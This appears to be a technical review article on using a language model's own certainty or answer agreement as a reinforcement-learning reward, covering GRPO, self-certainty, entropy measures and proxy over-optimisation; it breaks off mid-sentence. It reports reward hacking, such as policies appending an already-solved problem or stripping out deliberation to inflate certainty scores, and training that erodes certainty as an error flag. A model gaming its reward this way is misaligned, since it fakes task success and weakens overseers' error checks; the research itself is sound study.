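# Uncertainty as a reinforcement-learning reward for language-model reasoning, and how such rewards are gamed

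## How models are trained to reason, and how their uncertainty is measured

An uncertainty reward trains a language model using only the model's own output, without an answer key. The reward is based on how concentrated the model's probabilities are, or on how often several of its answers to the same question agree. Researchers took up such rewards in earnest in 2025, mostly for mathematics. Accuracy often rises at first, but with longer training it usually falls again while the reward keeps rising. To explain how this can happen, we start with the ordinary case, in which the trainer has the correct answers.

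### Sampling, reasoning traces and checked answers

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling routine draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats for the next position. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce different responses. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy* and is treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. One complete sampled response is called a *rollout*.

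Reasoning models write out their step-by-step working, called a *reasoning trace*, before the final answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores each rollout against a known correct answer or a reliable test, typically 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring rollouts more probable. A reward based on such an answer or test is called a *gold reward*.

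DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a well-documented case. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training it from a base model, without the usual stage of imitating human-written solutions. The model generated 16 rollouts per question. One reward was for correctness, which a program checked by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the generated code against test cases. A second reward, of equal weight, was for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, average accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Sampling several answers per problem and keeping the most common one raised it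 to 86.7 per cent.

*Pass@1* is the average accuracy of single samples. More generally, *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a question that the policy gets right with probability q on each attempt, it equals 1 − (1 − q)^k. Policies with the same pass@1 can differ in pass@k. A policy with a 50 per cent chance on every question has a pass@1 of 0.5 and a pass@8 of 0.996, while one that always solves half the questions and never solves the other half scores 0.5 on both. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Yue and colleagues in which RLVR raised pass@1 in mathematics and code but did not change pass@N, the same measure with N samples. One would expect this pattern from *sharpening*, a shift of probability towards responses the model already preferred.

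### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Most of the experiments on uncertainty rewards use the algorithm that trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of G rollouts for one prompt, collects their rewards, and gives each rollout an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If only the first rollout in a group of four is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The update makes every token of the first rollout more probable in its context and every token of the others less probable. Some implementations divide by G − 1 rather than G when computing the standard deviation, which gives advantages of 1.5 and −0.5 here; *OR Else* (2026) lists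 this convention among the things the estimate depends on. If all four rollouts are wrong, every numerator is zero and a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero, so every advantage is zero.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions with little variation in correctness. One correct rollout among sixteen receives an advantage of 3.87, while each of eight correct rollouts among sixteen receives 1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this weighting as a bias and reports a proposal to drop the division. Dropping it would reduce the weight on hard questions that the policy solves only occasionally, which may be where it has most to learn.

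Two further devices restrain the update. GRPO compares the probability of a rollout under the new policy with its probability under the policy that sampled it, and clips that ratio so that a single step gains nothing from going too far. It also subtracts a *KL penalty*. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between distributions P and Q is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

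The divergence between two distributions P and Q is zero when they are identical and grows as they separate, and swapping P and Q generally changes its value. The penalty is a small multiple of the divergence between the policy and a reference model, usually the model at the start of training. Guo and colleagues used a multiple of 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so their penalty did little to keep the policy close to its starting point.

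### Why trainers want to do without answer keys

Every new training question needs a new answer or test. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) argues that having people supply these becomes prohibitively expensive, and that reliable answers become harder to get once models match or surpass the experts who would write them. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that comprehensive test suites are rarely available for coding agents that work across whole repositories, and that running the tests requires isolated environments. Creative writing and open-ended questions may have no single correct answer.

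A learned reward model, trained to predict which responses people prefer, can be used on more kinds of tasks, but Guo and colleagues did not use one for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training. For the same reason, in a later stage of training DeepSeek-R1, they used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. An uncertainty reward looks attractive by comparison because it needs no annotators or second model to train, and the probabilities it uses are already computed when the rollout is sampled.

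### Measuring certainty within one response

Here x is the prompt, y is a response of T tokens, and p_t is the model's distribution over its vocabulary V at position t. A certainty measure can use the whole distribution or only the probability of the sampled token.

*Token entropy* is the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. The reward is its negative, averaged over the response:

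$$H(p_t)=-\sum_{v\in V}p_t(v)\log p_t(v),\qquad r=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(p_t)$$

*Length-normalised log-probability* uses only the drawn tokens:

$$r=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t(y_t)$$

Several papers, including those by He, Jin and Zhang and their colleagues, call this "trajectory-level entropy", although it is a property of one sampled response rather than an entropy. It is related to entropy because its expected value at a given position, over random draws of the token, equals −H(p_t).

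*Whole-sequence probability* is the product of the drawn tokens' probabilities, p_1(y_1) × … × p_T(y_T), so it strongly favours short responses. At 0.9 per token, a 50-token response has a probability of about 0.005 and a 100-token response about 0.00003. The shorter one therefore gets nearly 200 times the reward, whereas the length-normalised measure scores them equally.

*Self-certainty* comes from Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, who wanted a cheap way to pick the best of N responses. It is the divergence of the model's distribution from the uniform distribution U, which gives every token the same probability:

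$$\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p_t)=-\log|V|-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\log p_t(v)$$

The reward averages this over positions, and higher means more certain. Some papers print the signs wrongly. Jin and colleagues, for instance, define the measure correctly as KL(U‖p_t) but expand it as log|V| plus the average log-probability. That reverses the sign, so the value would fall as the model grew more certain. The positive log|V| belongs to the opposite divergence, KL(p_t‖U), which equals log|V| − H(p_t) and is therefore just token entropy with its sign reversed and a constant added.

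*Probability disparity* is the gap between the most probable token and the runner-up, averaged over positions.

A four-token vocabulary is enough to compare the measures that use the whole distribution. Entropy and self-certainty are in nats because they are calculated with natural logarithms.

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Token entropy | Self-certainty | Top-two gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |
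| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.6 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 2.08 | 0.96 |
| 0.997, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.02 | 3.80 | 0.996 |

For the second row, self-certainty is −log 4 − ¼(log 0.7 + 3 log 0.1) = −1.39 + 1.82 = 0.43. All three measures put the rows in the same order, but between the last two rows entropy falls by only 0.15 nats and the gap barely changes, while self-certainty rises by 1.7. Self-certainty can keep rising without limit because it counts every token in the vocabulary equally, and an unlikely token can always become less likely.

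Zhang and colleagues proved that rewards based on token entropy, self-certainty and length-normalised log-probability all push the policy towards lower entropy. Rewarding low token entropy is the same as minimising the policy's entropy. The other two results rely on simplifying assumptions. Both require a policy with a separate adjustable parameter for every choice in every context, and the log-probability result also requires a particular update rule. When an update favours options that already have high probability, the distribution becomes more concentrated.

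### Measuring agreement among several responses

The other family of rewards compares final answers within a group. A *majority-vote reward* is 1 for each rollout whose final answer is the most common in the group and 0 for the rest. The majority answer serves as a *pseudo-label*, an answer that the model itself supplies and that training then treats as correct. A softer variant sorts responses into *semantic clusters*, sets of responses with the same meaning, and pays each rollout the fraction of the group in its cluster:

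$$r_i=\frac{|C(y_i)|}{G}$$

Suppose four rollouts end in the answers 12, 12, 15 and 9. The majority-vote rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The cluster rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which give the same advantages. If the correct answer is 15, both rewards give the only correct rollout a negative advantage, whereas a gold reward would have given advantages of −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 and −0.58.

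Agreement is harder to measure than certainty because it requires several rollouts and a rule for deciding when two answers match. He et al. note that such rules work well for mathematics but are unsuited to many general tasks.

### The assumption that certainty goes with correctness

None of these formulas includes the correct answer. Using them as rewards assumes that an answer is more likely to be right if the model is certain of it or gives it repeatedly.

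According to He and colleagues, the assumption comes from semi-supervised classification, where a classifier learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. They trace it in particular to entropy minimisation, which Grandvalet and Bengio introduced in 2004 and which penalises uncertain predictions on the unlabelled examples. The method assumes that the boundary between two classes should run through regions with few examples, so a good classifier should rarely be uncertain. The labelled examples stay in the training objective and steer the classifier towards the correct classes. A language model trained on an uncertainty reward alone has only what it learned earlier to guide it in this way.

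Kang and colleagues' results for self-certainty support a weak form of the assumption. They sampled 64 responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on fairly hard problems from the MATH benchmark, and correct responses had higher self-certainty on average than incorrect ones. Perplexity, a transform of length-normalised log-probability, separated the two poorly and disproportionately favoured responses that never reached an answer. But on mathematics problems with clear final answers, picking the most self-certain response was less accurate than a majority vote over the same number of samples, because some responses had spuriously high self-certainty. A correlation of this kind can be good enough for choosing among responses from a fixed model, but training requires more than that.

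None of these scores is a probability of being correct, a point on which Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, insist: it would take additional calibration or grounding to read them that way. *Calibration* is the match between confidence and the actual frequency of being right. A model is well calibrated if, of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 in a hundred are correct. (Trainers can also reward calibration directly, by applying scoring rules to the confidence a model states.)

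GRPO compares rollouts for the same prompt, so certainty helps only if the more certain rollouts *within a group* are more often right. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model could be well calibrated overall, with high certainty on easy questions and low certainty on hard ones, even if its certainty didn't indicate which of four attempts at one hard question was most likely to be right.

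The normalisation makes this worse. Adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the advantages essentially unchanged. Self-certainty scores of 20.1, 20.2, 20.3 and 20.4 therefore produce the same advantages as scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, namely −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If all four answers are wrong, a gold reward does not change the policy, but the certainty reward reinforces the most certain answer as strongly as if the scores had differed widely.

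### What happens when a policy optimises a proxy

Certainty is a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for what the trainer wants. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the intended goal, or that damage it. The classic measurements of how proxies fail under optimisation concern learned reward models. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed a true reward that they could measure as often as they liked. Human judges would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised a policy against each proxy while recording the gold score.

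The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. To measure how far the policy had moved, Gao and colleagues used d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. Two curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The best-of-n curve describes sampling n responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, and the second curve describes reinforcement learning. In both, α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the proxy becomes unreliable. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more preference data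 gave better gold scores. Larger policies gained less from the optimisation but peaked at almost the same distance.

Adding a KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might be sensitive to their settings. They also observed that ordinary noise cannot explain the fall in gold score. If a proxy equals the true reward plus well-behaved independent noise, selecting hard on the proxy partly selects for noise but still raises the true reward. For the true reward to fall, the proxy must have errors that optimisation can exploit.

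Later work extended the curve and partly explained it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation even in methods that fit a policy to preference data without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula still fitted when win rates judged by GPT-4 replaced the gold score, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the effect of the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in which the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. Their model treats the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses,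 and the trainer can only treat all others as average. The best of 2M draws exceeds the mean only by an amount that grows like √log M, so moving the policy to a KL divergence beyond log M adds no gain and risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested how peak gold reward depends on the number of comparisons, M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a √log M curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 57.1 per cent for a straight line in M. A log M curve explained 99.0 per cent, so the experiment firmly establishes that returns diminish steeply, but not which of the two curves is right. Under the √log M formula, increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the peak by about 40 per cent. The tests used selection and reweighting of sampled responses, and Aouad and colleagues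 left policy training for later work.

These results apply only partly to uncertainty rewards, because they involve reward models that stay fixed while the policy changes. When the reward is computed from the policy's own current probabilities, every update also changes how outputs are scored. If the policy's token probabilities go from (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) at every position, its self-certainty rises nearly fivefold. This can happen while the most likely token at each position stays the same, whether that token is right or wrong.

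## Rewarding self-certainty in mathematics and in code

Xuandong Zhao, Zhewei Kang and Dawn Song devised self-certainty as a way to choose among finished responses. In 2025, with two colleagues, they turned it into a training reward in a method called Intuitor. Intuitor is GRPO with each rollout's usual reward replaced by its self-certainty, the average divergence of the next-token distribution from a uniform one.

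Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, two small base models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition questions. They sampled seven rollouts per problem and used 128 problems per step, so 58 steps took the policy through the data once. For comparison they ran the same training with a gold reward and with a majority-vote reward. The 3B model's scores, in per cent, were:

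| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 | 37.7 |
| Gold reward | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 | 40.3 |
| Majority-vote reward | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 | 39.8 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 | 37.9 |

GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH500 contains 500 problems from the MATH test set. LiveCodeBench tests whether a model can write working programs, CRUXEval-O tests whether it can predict the output of a short program, and MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

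Self-certainty raised the MATH500 score by 6.8 points, compared with 9.2 for the gold reward. The gap is small for a test of this size, since a score near 60 per cent on 500 questions has a standard error of about two points. More surprisingly, although all of the training was on mathematics, self-certainty raised the LiveCodeBench score by six points, while the gold reward slightly lowered it.

Some of that gain came from attempting the task at all. In Zhao and colleagues' examples, the gold-trained model sometimes returned the empty code template from the prompt or declined to answer, while the Intuitor model wrote a plan and then a program. On one problem, the Intuitor model also returned the empty template at steps 10 and 20, then made its first real attempt, which was wrong, at step 30. The 1.5B model is a more extreme case. Before training, it produced mostly repetitive nonsense when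 prompted in chat style, and scored 0.2 per cent on GSM8K and 9.0 per cent on MATH500. After Intuitor training, it scored 71.1 and 53.0 per cent. Better reasoning probably doesn't explain all of that rise.

The method also worked on larger models, after changes to the training recipe. Qwen2.5-7B reached 75.0 per cent on MATH500 with either self-certainty or gold answers as the reward, and Qwen2.5-14B reached 77.0 with self-certainty and 75.8 with gold answers. The original recipe broke down on the 7B model almost at once. Before training, that model already tended to solve the given problem and then start an unrelated one, and training strengthened this tendency. Zhao and colleagues simplified the prompt, cut the learning rate to a third and sampled more rollouts, and training then ran smoothly. Intuitor can only select among things the model already does, and the base version of Llama-3.2-3B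 never left near-zero accuracy, probably because it had not learned the chat format.

### The frozen scorer

Intuitor normally scores responses using the current policy's probabilities, so the scorer changes with every update. Zhao and colleagues also tried scoring the policy's responses with a frozen copy of the base model. Both runs used a reduced batch of 224 responses per update.

With the frozen scorer, the policy learned near the 100th update to append a second, already solved problem after finishing its answer. Response length rose sharply and validation accuracy collapsed. Neither happened during the run with the updated scorer.

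The exploit works because the reward averages self-certainty over all the tokens in a response. Suppose a solution has 400 tokens with an average self-certainty of 20, and the appended problem has 400 tokens of familiar text averaging 30. The average for the whole response rises to 25, although the solution has not improved. Accuracy probably fell because an automatic checker looking for the final answer finds the answer to the appended problem instead.

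Appending a familiar problem to a solution gains less when the scorer is updated during training. A frozen scorer always gives the same text the same score, so any passage that makes the base model certain keeps raising the reward, however much the policy changes. When the policy scores itself, its certainty also rises on ordinary solutions as training makes them more probable. Suppose appending the problem used to raise a response's average score from 20 to 25. If the genuine solution now averages 28, the same addition raises it only to 29. GRPO's normalisation would magnify even that one-point gain if the rollouts in a group were otherwise identical, but they differ in other ways too, and those differences now count for relatively more.

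The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes the general version of this argument. During training, a policy drifts towards text on which a fixed evaluator is no longer reliable, and revising the evaluator along the way counters the drift. The survey adds that revision is not enough if policy and evaluator settle together into a new form of hacking. Intuitor is exposed to this risk. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reserves the term "evaluator-policy co-adaptation" for cases where the scorer is revised in response to the policy's adaptation. Intuitor's scorer changes only because it is the policy, without any outside information or anyone finding and correcting an error in it.

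The evidence for lasting resistance to gaming is weak. If the group size stayed at seven, each update's 224 responses covered 32 problems, so 100 updates covered fewer than half of the MATH problems. Under the updated scorer, the 7B model increasingly moved on to an unrelated problem. The 3B model's prompt, unlike the 1.5B model's, also instructed it to stop as soon as it had written its boxed answer, which alone would discourage appended problems.

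In a longer run, updating the scorer delayed the exploit but did not remove it. Ghimire, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on MATH with Intuitor's settings, but for 300 steps instead of 58. (Feng also co-wrote the Intuitor paper.) Accuracy on the training rollouts rose steeply during the first pass through the data, then later fell as responses grew longer. Inspection showed that the policy was appending new, unrelated questions to its answers.

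### Direct optimisation, the KL penalty and rival rewards

Another ablation concerns how the reward reaches the parameters. Write s_θ(y) for the self-certainty of response y under a policy with parameters θ. The gradient of its expected value has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[s_\theta(y)]=\mathbb{E}\big[s_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta s_\theta(y)\big]$$

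The first part makes high-scoring responses more probable. The second changes the parameters so that the same response gets a higher score. Intuitor uses only the first, with the normalised advantage in place of the raw score, so a response is reinforced only if it scores higher than others in its group. Zhao and colleagues also tried minimising negative self-certainty as an ordinary loss, which follows the second part. This raises the certainty of every response, right or wrong, without comparing them. Accuracy rose at first, and then the model collapsed.

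Intuitor still raises certainty, but only indirectly, through sharpening.

The KL penalty had little effect on mathematics but a large effect on code. With no penalty, the 3B model scored 59.8 per cent on MATH500, and with penalties up to 0.01 it scored between 61.2 and 61.8. On LiveCodeBench it scored 8.1 per cent with no penalty, 9.0 at 0.0001, 15.3 at 0.005 and 13.0 at 0.01. The untrained model scored 9.3, so the transfer to programming appears on this benchmark only at the two stronger settings. CRUXEval-O scores improved at every setting, so that part of the transfer depends less on the penalty. The list of training settings gives a penalty of 0.0005 for the main run, but that run's scores match the 0.005 row exactly, so one of the figures is presumably a mistake.

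Zhao and colleagues tried other rewards in the same set-up, and all of them did worse. When rewarded for low token entropy, the 1.5B model began printing the same character for every prompt within a few updates. The 3B model trained on that reward reached about the same peak as with self-certainty, then declined steadily over two passes. Rewarding raw log-probability made responses shorter and shorter, while rewarding length-normalised log-probability made them longer and longer. Random rewards of 0 or 1 badly damaged the 3B model, which at least shows that not just any reward would have produced Intuitor's gains.

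### Four certainty rewards on programming problems

Jin and colleagues, a group that also included Zhao and Song, tested certainty rewards on code and got much less favorable results. They compared four certainty rewards with a gold reward from test cases. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to write long reasoning traces by imitating 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1. They trained it on 6,753 competitive programming problems without a KL penalty. Each step used 64 problems with 16 rollouts per problem, and each rollout was capped at 8,192 tokens.

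On the fifth release of LiveCodeBench, which has 279 problems, the gold-reward run stood at 15.4 per cent at step 100. All four certainty rewards came close to that figure or passed it, and then fell back:

| Certainty reward | Peak accuracy (%) | Accuracy late in the run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.2, around step 50 | 9.3, step 200 |
| Token entropy | 16.6, around step 30 | 13.9, step 160 |
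| Length-normalised log-probability | 15.1, around step 50 | 13.9, step 170 |
| Probability disparity | 15.0, around step 40 | 13.3, step 150 |

Token entropy's 1.2-point lead at its peak is three or four problems, so it is best read as a tie. Self-certainty's loss of 5.9 points is about sixteen problems. The certainty rewards still trailed the gold reward when more attempts were sampled. At step 80, with responses of up to 16,000 tokens, pass@8 was 30.8 per cent for the gold reward and 26.9 per cent for the better of the two entropy-type rewards.

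The responses themselves changed far more than the accuracy did.

| Measure | Early in training | Certainty rewards, step 100 | Gold reward, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | about 7,300 | 731–1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Reasoning words | 12.5 | 4.2–5.3 | 11.4 |
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 30.6–36.2 | 24.5 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |

Jin and colleagues describe their figure for reasoning words as a density in one place and a count in another. If it is a count, the number of these words fell proportionally less than the length of the responses. In either case, the responses no longer contained long working.

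All four rewards average over positions, so they don't reward brevity directly, but the average rises when a policy leaves out text it is unsure of. In a reasoning trace, that is the text where the model explores, checks its work and changes course. Suppose 6,000 tokens of reasoning average a self-certainty of 23 and the 500 tokens of code that follow average 32. The whole response then averages 23.7. If the reasoning shrinks to 300 tokens with the same average and the code stays the same, the response averages 28.6.

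A model can raise its average certainty by appending a familiar problem, which adds text it is certain of, or by deleting the deliberation, where it is uncertain. Which happens may depend on the starting model. A policy already writing 7,300 tokens under a cap of 8,192 can cut far more than it can add. Even so, with 16 rollouts per problem, the longest runs using token entropy, log-probability or probability disparity as the reward ended with responses of 8,000 tokens or more and output entropy near zero. With 8 or 12 rollouts, runs using the same rewards ended with short responses.

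Random rewards did better relative to certainty rewards here than in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. When Jin and colleagues repeated the 1.5B experiment with a cap of 16,000 tokens, the gold reward reached 18.5 per cent on LiveCodeBench, compared with 15.2 per cent for random rewards and 14.5 per cent for the best certainty reward. Random rewards also beat all four certainty rewards on the 2024 AIME.

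Qwen3-4B was the exception. It scored 41.5 per cent with self-certainty on the fifth release of LiveCodeBench, against 34.6 with the gold reward, and the lead lasted to step 105. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the model's capacity. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is larger and collapsed much as the 1.5B model did. The advantage may also be narrower than the first result suggests, because on the next release of LiveCodeBench, which has newer problems, the model scored 26.3 with self-certainty and 26.5 with the gold reward.

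Changing the settings altered the speed of the decline. For self-certainty, accuracy was 13.0 per cent at step 80 with a KL penalty of 0.005, while runs with 8 and 12 rollouts were at 14.6 per cent at step 80 and 14.2 per cent at step 70, respectively. Jin and colleagues compare these results with the standard run's 9.3 per cent at step 200, which favours the alternatives because they stopped much earlier. With a higher sampling temperature, which makes samples more varied, self-certainty peaked higher, at 15.8 per cent, but finished lower, at 11.0 per cent. Jin and colleagues nonetheless recommend high temperatures, which makes sense only if one plans to stop training early.

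They also tried *test-time training*, in which the model trains on the questions it will be tested on, without their answers. They used the 279 LiveCodeBench problems. The decline was slower, with response length collapsing around step 70, but with self-certainty as the reward, accuracy on those problems still fell from 16 to 10 per cent. With token entropy, accuracy held at about 14 per cent. Log-probability did very well at first, with a pass@32 of about 80 per cent on the 2024 AIME at step 50, but then declined too.

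### Does certainty still separate right answers from wrong ones?

Both groups of researchers checked whether certainty was still linked to correctness after training. They divided a trained model's responses into correct and incorrect and applied the Mann–Whitney U test, which compares how the two sets rank on certainty. Jin and colleagues report the result as a rank-biserial correlation, which is the chance that a random correct response is more certain than a random incorrect one, minus the chance that it is less certain. A value of 0 means that certainty carries no information about correctness, and 0.4 means that the correct response is more certain in 70% of comparisons.

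On MATH500, Zhao and colleagues found that certainty separated right from wrong answers best in the model trained with Intuitor, ahead of the gold-trained model. But on LiveCodeBench at step 105, Jin and colleagues found that all four certainty measures separated right from wrong better in the gold-trained model than in the self-certainty model. Training on certainty had raised the certainty scores of both correct and incorrect programs and narrowed the gap between them. Overall certainty rose in both studies.

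Self-certainty can also be an unreliable reward in mathematics. Using the same task and 3B model as Zhao and colleagues, Ghimire and colleagues found that self-certainty did not reliably distinguish correct from incorrect responses on MATH-500, and that Intuitor raised confidence regardless of correctness. Code may make the problem worse, because most tokens in a program are predictable syntax, and a single bad line can make the program fail while barely changing its average self-certainty.

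The starting models also differed. Qwen2.5's base versions produced many malformed responses, so certainty may partly separate coherent text from rambling, which would also separate many right answers from wrong ones. A distilled reasoning model is fluent whether it is right or wrong, so certainty would not help in this way. This explanation is a conjecture, though the odd result on Qwen3-4B does suggest that the starting model matters.

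Run length explains more if it is measured by how far the policy has moved. The studies hardly differ in passes through the data, since one pass ended at step 105 for Jin and colleagues and at step 58 for Zhao and colleagues. The clearest evidence that longer training does the damage is Ghimire and colleagues' run, in which accuracy rose in the first pass and fell later. But collapse can come within a similar number of steps under other settings. When Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Intuitor on Qwen3-1.7B in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54 between steps 30 and 80, while validation accuracy fell from 73.43 per cent to zero. Accuracy also fell to zero on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had improved steadily in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Zhao and colleagues' own 7B model degraded at one learning rate and trained well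 at a third of that rate. A short run at a high learning rate can thus have the same effect as a long run at a low one. Still, He and colleagues compared several rewards in mathematics and found that self-certainty was among the slower ones to fail.

Lu and colleagues partly blame the averaging of self-certainty across each response's tokens. They ranked the tokens by certainty and rewarded only one band of the ranking at a time. Rewarding the most certain tenth gave quick gains and then a steep decline, while rewarding the least certain tenth kept more of the gain and ended at about 60 per cent. In one response from late in training, the model repeatedly checked its list of the divisors of 284 but left out 142, which it had computed a few lines earlier. That response's average self-certainty was 101.60, up from 93.74 at the best checkpoint.

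Their remedy replaces the average with a vote, which also uses no outside information. They rank each response's tokens from most to least certain and compare two responses at ten points along the ranking. One response beats another if it is ahead at eight or more points. A response earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of its eligible peers, and 0 otherwise. They exclude responses too short to compare and groups in which every reward is the same. On Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy on the training batch fell from 75.2 per cent midway through training to 71.1 at the end, while Intuitor's fell from 68.6 to 24.6.

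The loss of separation matters beyond training, because people also use certainty to flag errors, sending responses below some threshold to a person or a stronger model for checking. Training on certainty undermines this in two ways. First, it shifts the scale. The distilled model's self-certainty averaged 23.8 at the start and over 30 at step 100, so a threshold of 25 would have caught many of its responses at the start and very few by step 100. A trainer with some labelled examples can fix this by choosing a new threshold. Second, training can weaken the ranking, which a new threshold can't fix. If wrong programs score about as high as right ones, any threshold that catches most of the errors also catches most of the correct work. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend checking the calibration of a model trained on such rewards on tasks with known answers, and testing it against an external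 checker. Jin and colleagues' evidence suggests that training on test results makes a model's certainty more useful for catching mistakes than training on certainty does.

Both tests pool responses to different problems, so they don't measure whether certainty picks out the better of several attempts at the *same* problem, which GRPO depends on. Zhao and colleagues' favourable result therefore supports the reward less strongly than it appears to.

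### Starting with certainty and finishing with gold rewards

If certainty rewards help early and harm later, a trainer might start with them and then switch to gold rewards. This looked promising in mathematics. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for one pass with Intuitor and then one with gold rewards, and it scored 67.2 per cent on MATH500, compared with 64.4 per cent after two passes with gold rewards. The difference is 14 questions out of 500, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Mixing the two signals by averaging their advantages at every step gave 63.2 per cent, no better than a single pass with gold rewards alone.

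Jin and colleagues tried the switch in code by taking checkpoints from the self-certainty run and training each for 40 more steps on test results. The step-50 checkpoint reached 15.1 per cent, close to the 15.4 per cent of a run that used tests throughout. The step-80 checkpoint reached 12.5 per cent, and the step-105 checkpoint 12.0 per cent. The step-50 result shows that 50 steps of certainty training did no lasting harm. It shows that this warm-up reduces the number of test cases needed only if 40 steps of training on test results from the original model would have ended lower. Jin and colleagues conclude that the warm-up brings no significant improvement.

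The late checkpoints recover poorly because their output has lost variety. When sixteen rollouts are nearly identical, they tend to pass or fail together, and every advantage is then zero. Recovery also depended on which reward had been used before the switch to test results. After token-entropy training, 40 steps on test results brought accuracy to 14.8 per cent from the step-105 checkpoint, compared with 15.1 from the step-50 checkpoint. After probability-disparity training, the figures were 14.2 and 14.6. Log-probability training had narrowed the output most. During training on test results from its step-105 checkpoint, accuracy reached 13.9 per cent and then fell to 12.9.

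## Rewarding low entropy, and what the early gains consist of

Token entropy is a more familiar measure of certainty than self-certainty, and in May 2025 three groups reported large gains from lowering it. Some of their models did as well as models trained on gold rewards. Later experiments traced much of the improvement to how the models finished and formatted their answers, and some of it to test questions they had probably seen before.

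### Three reports of large gains

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, called their method EM-RL and tried two rewards:

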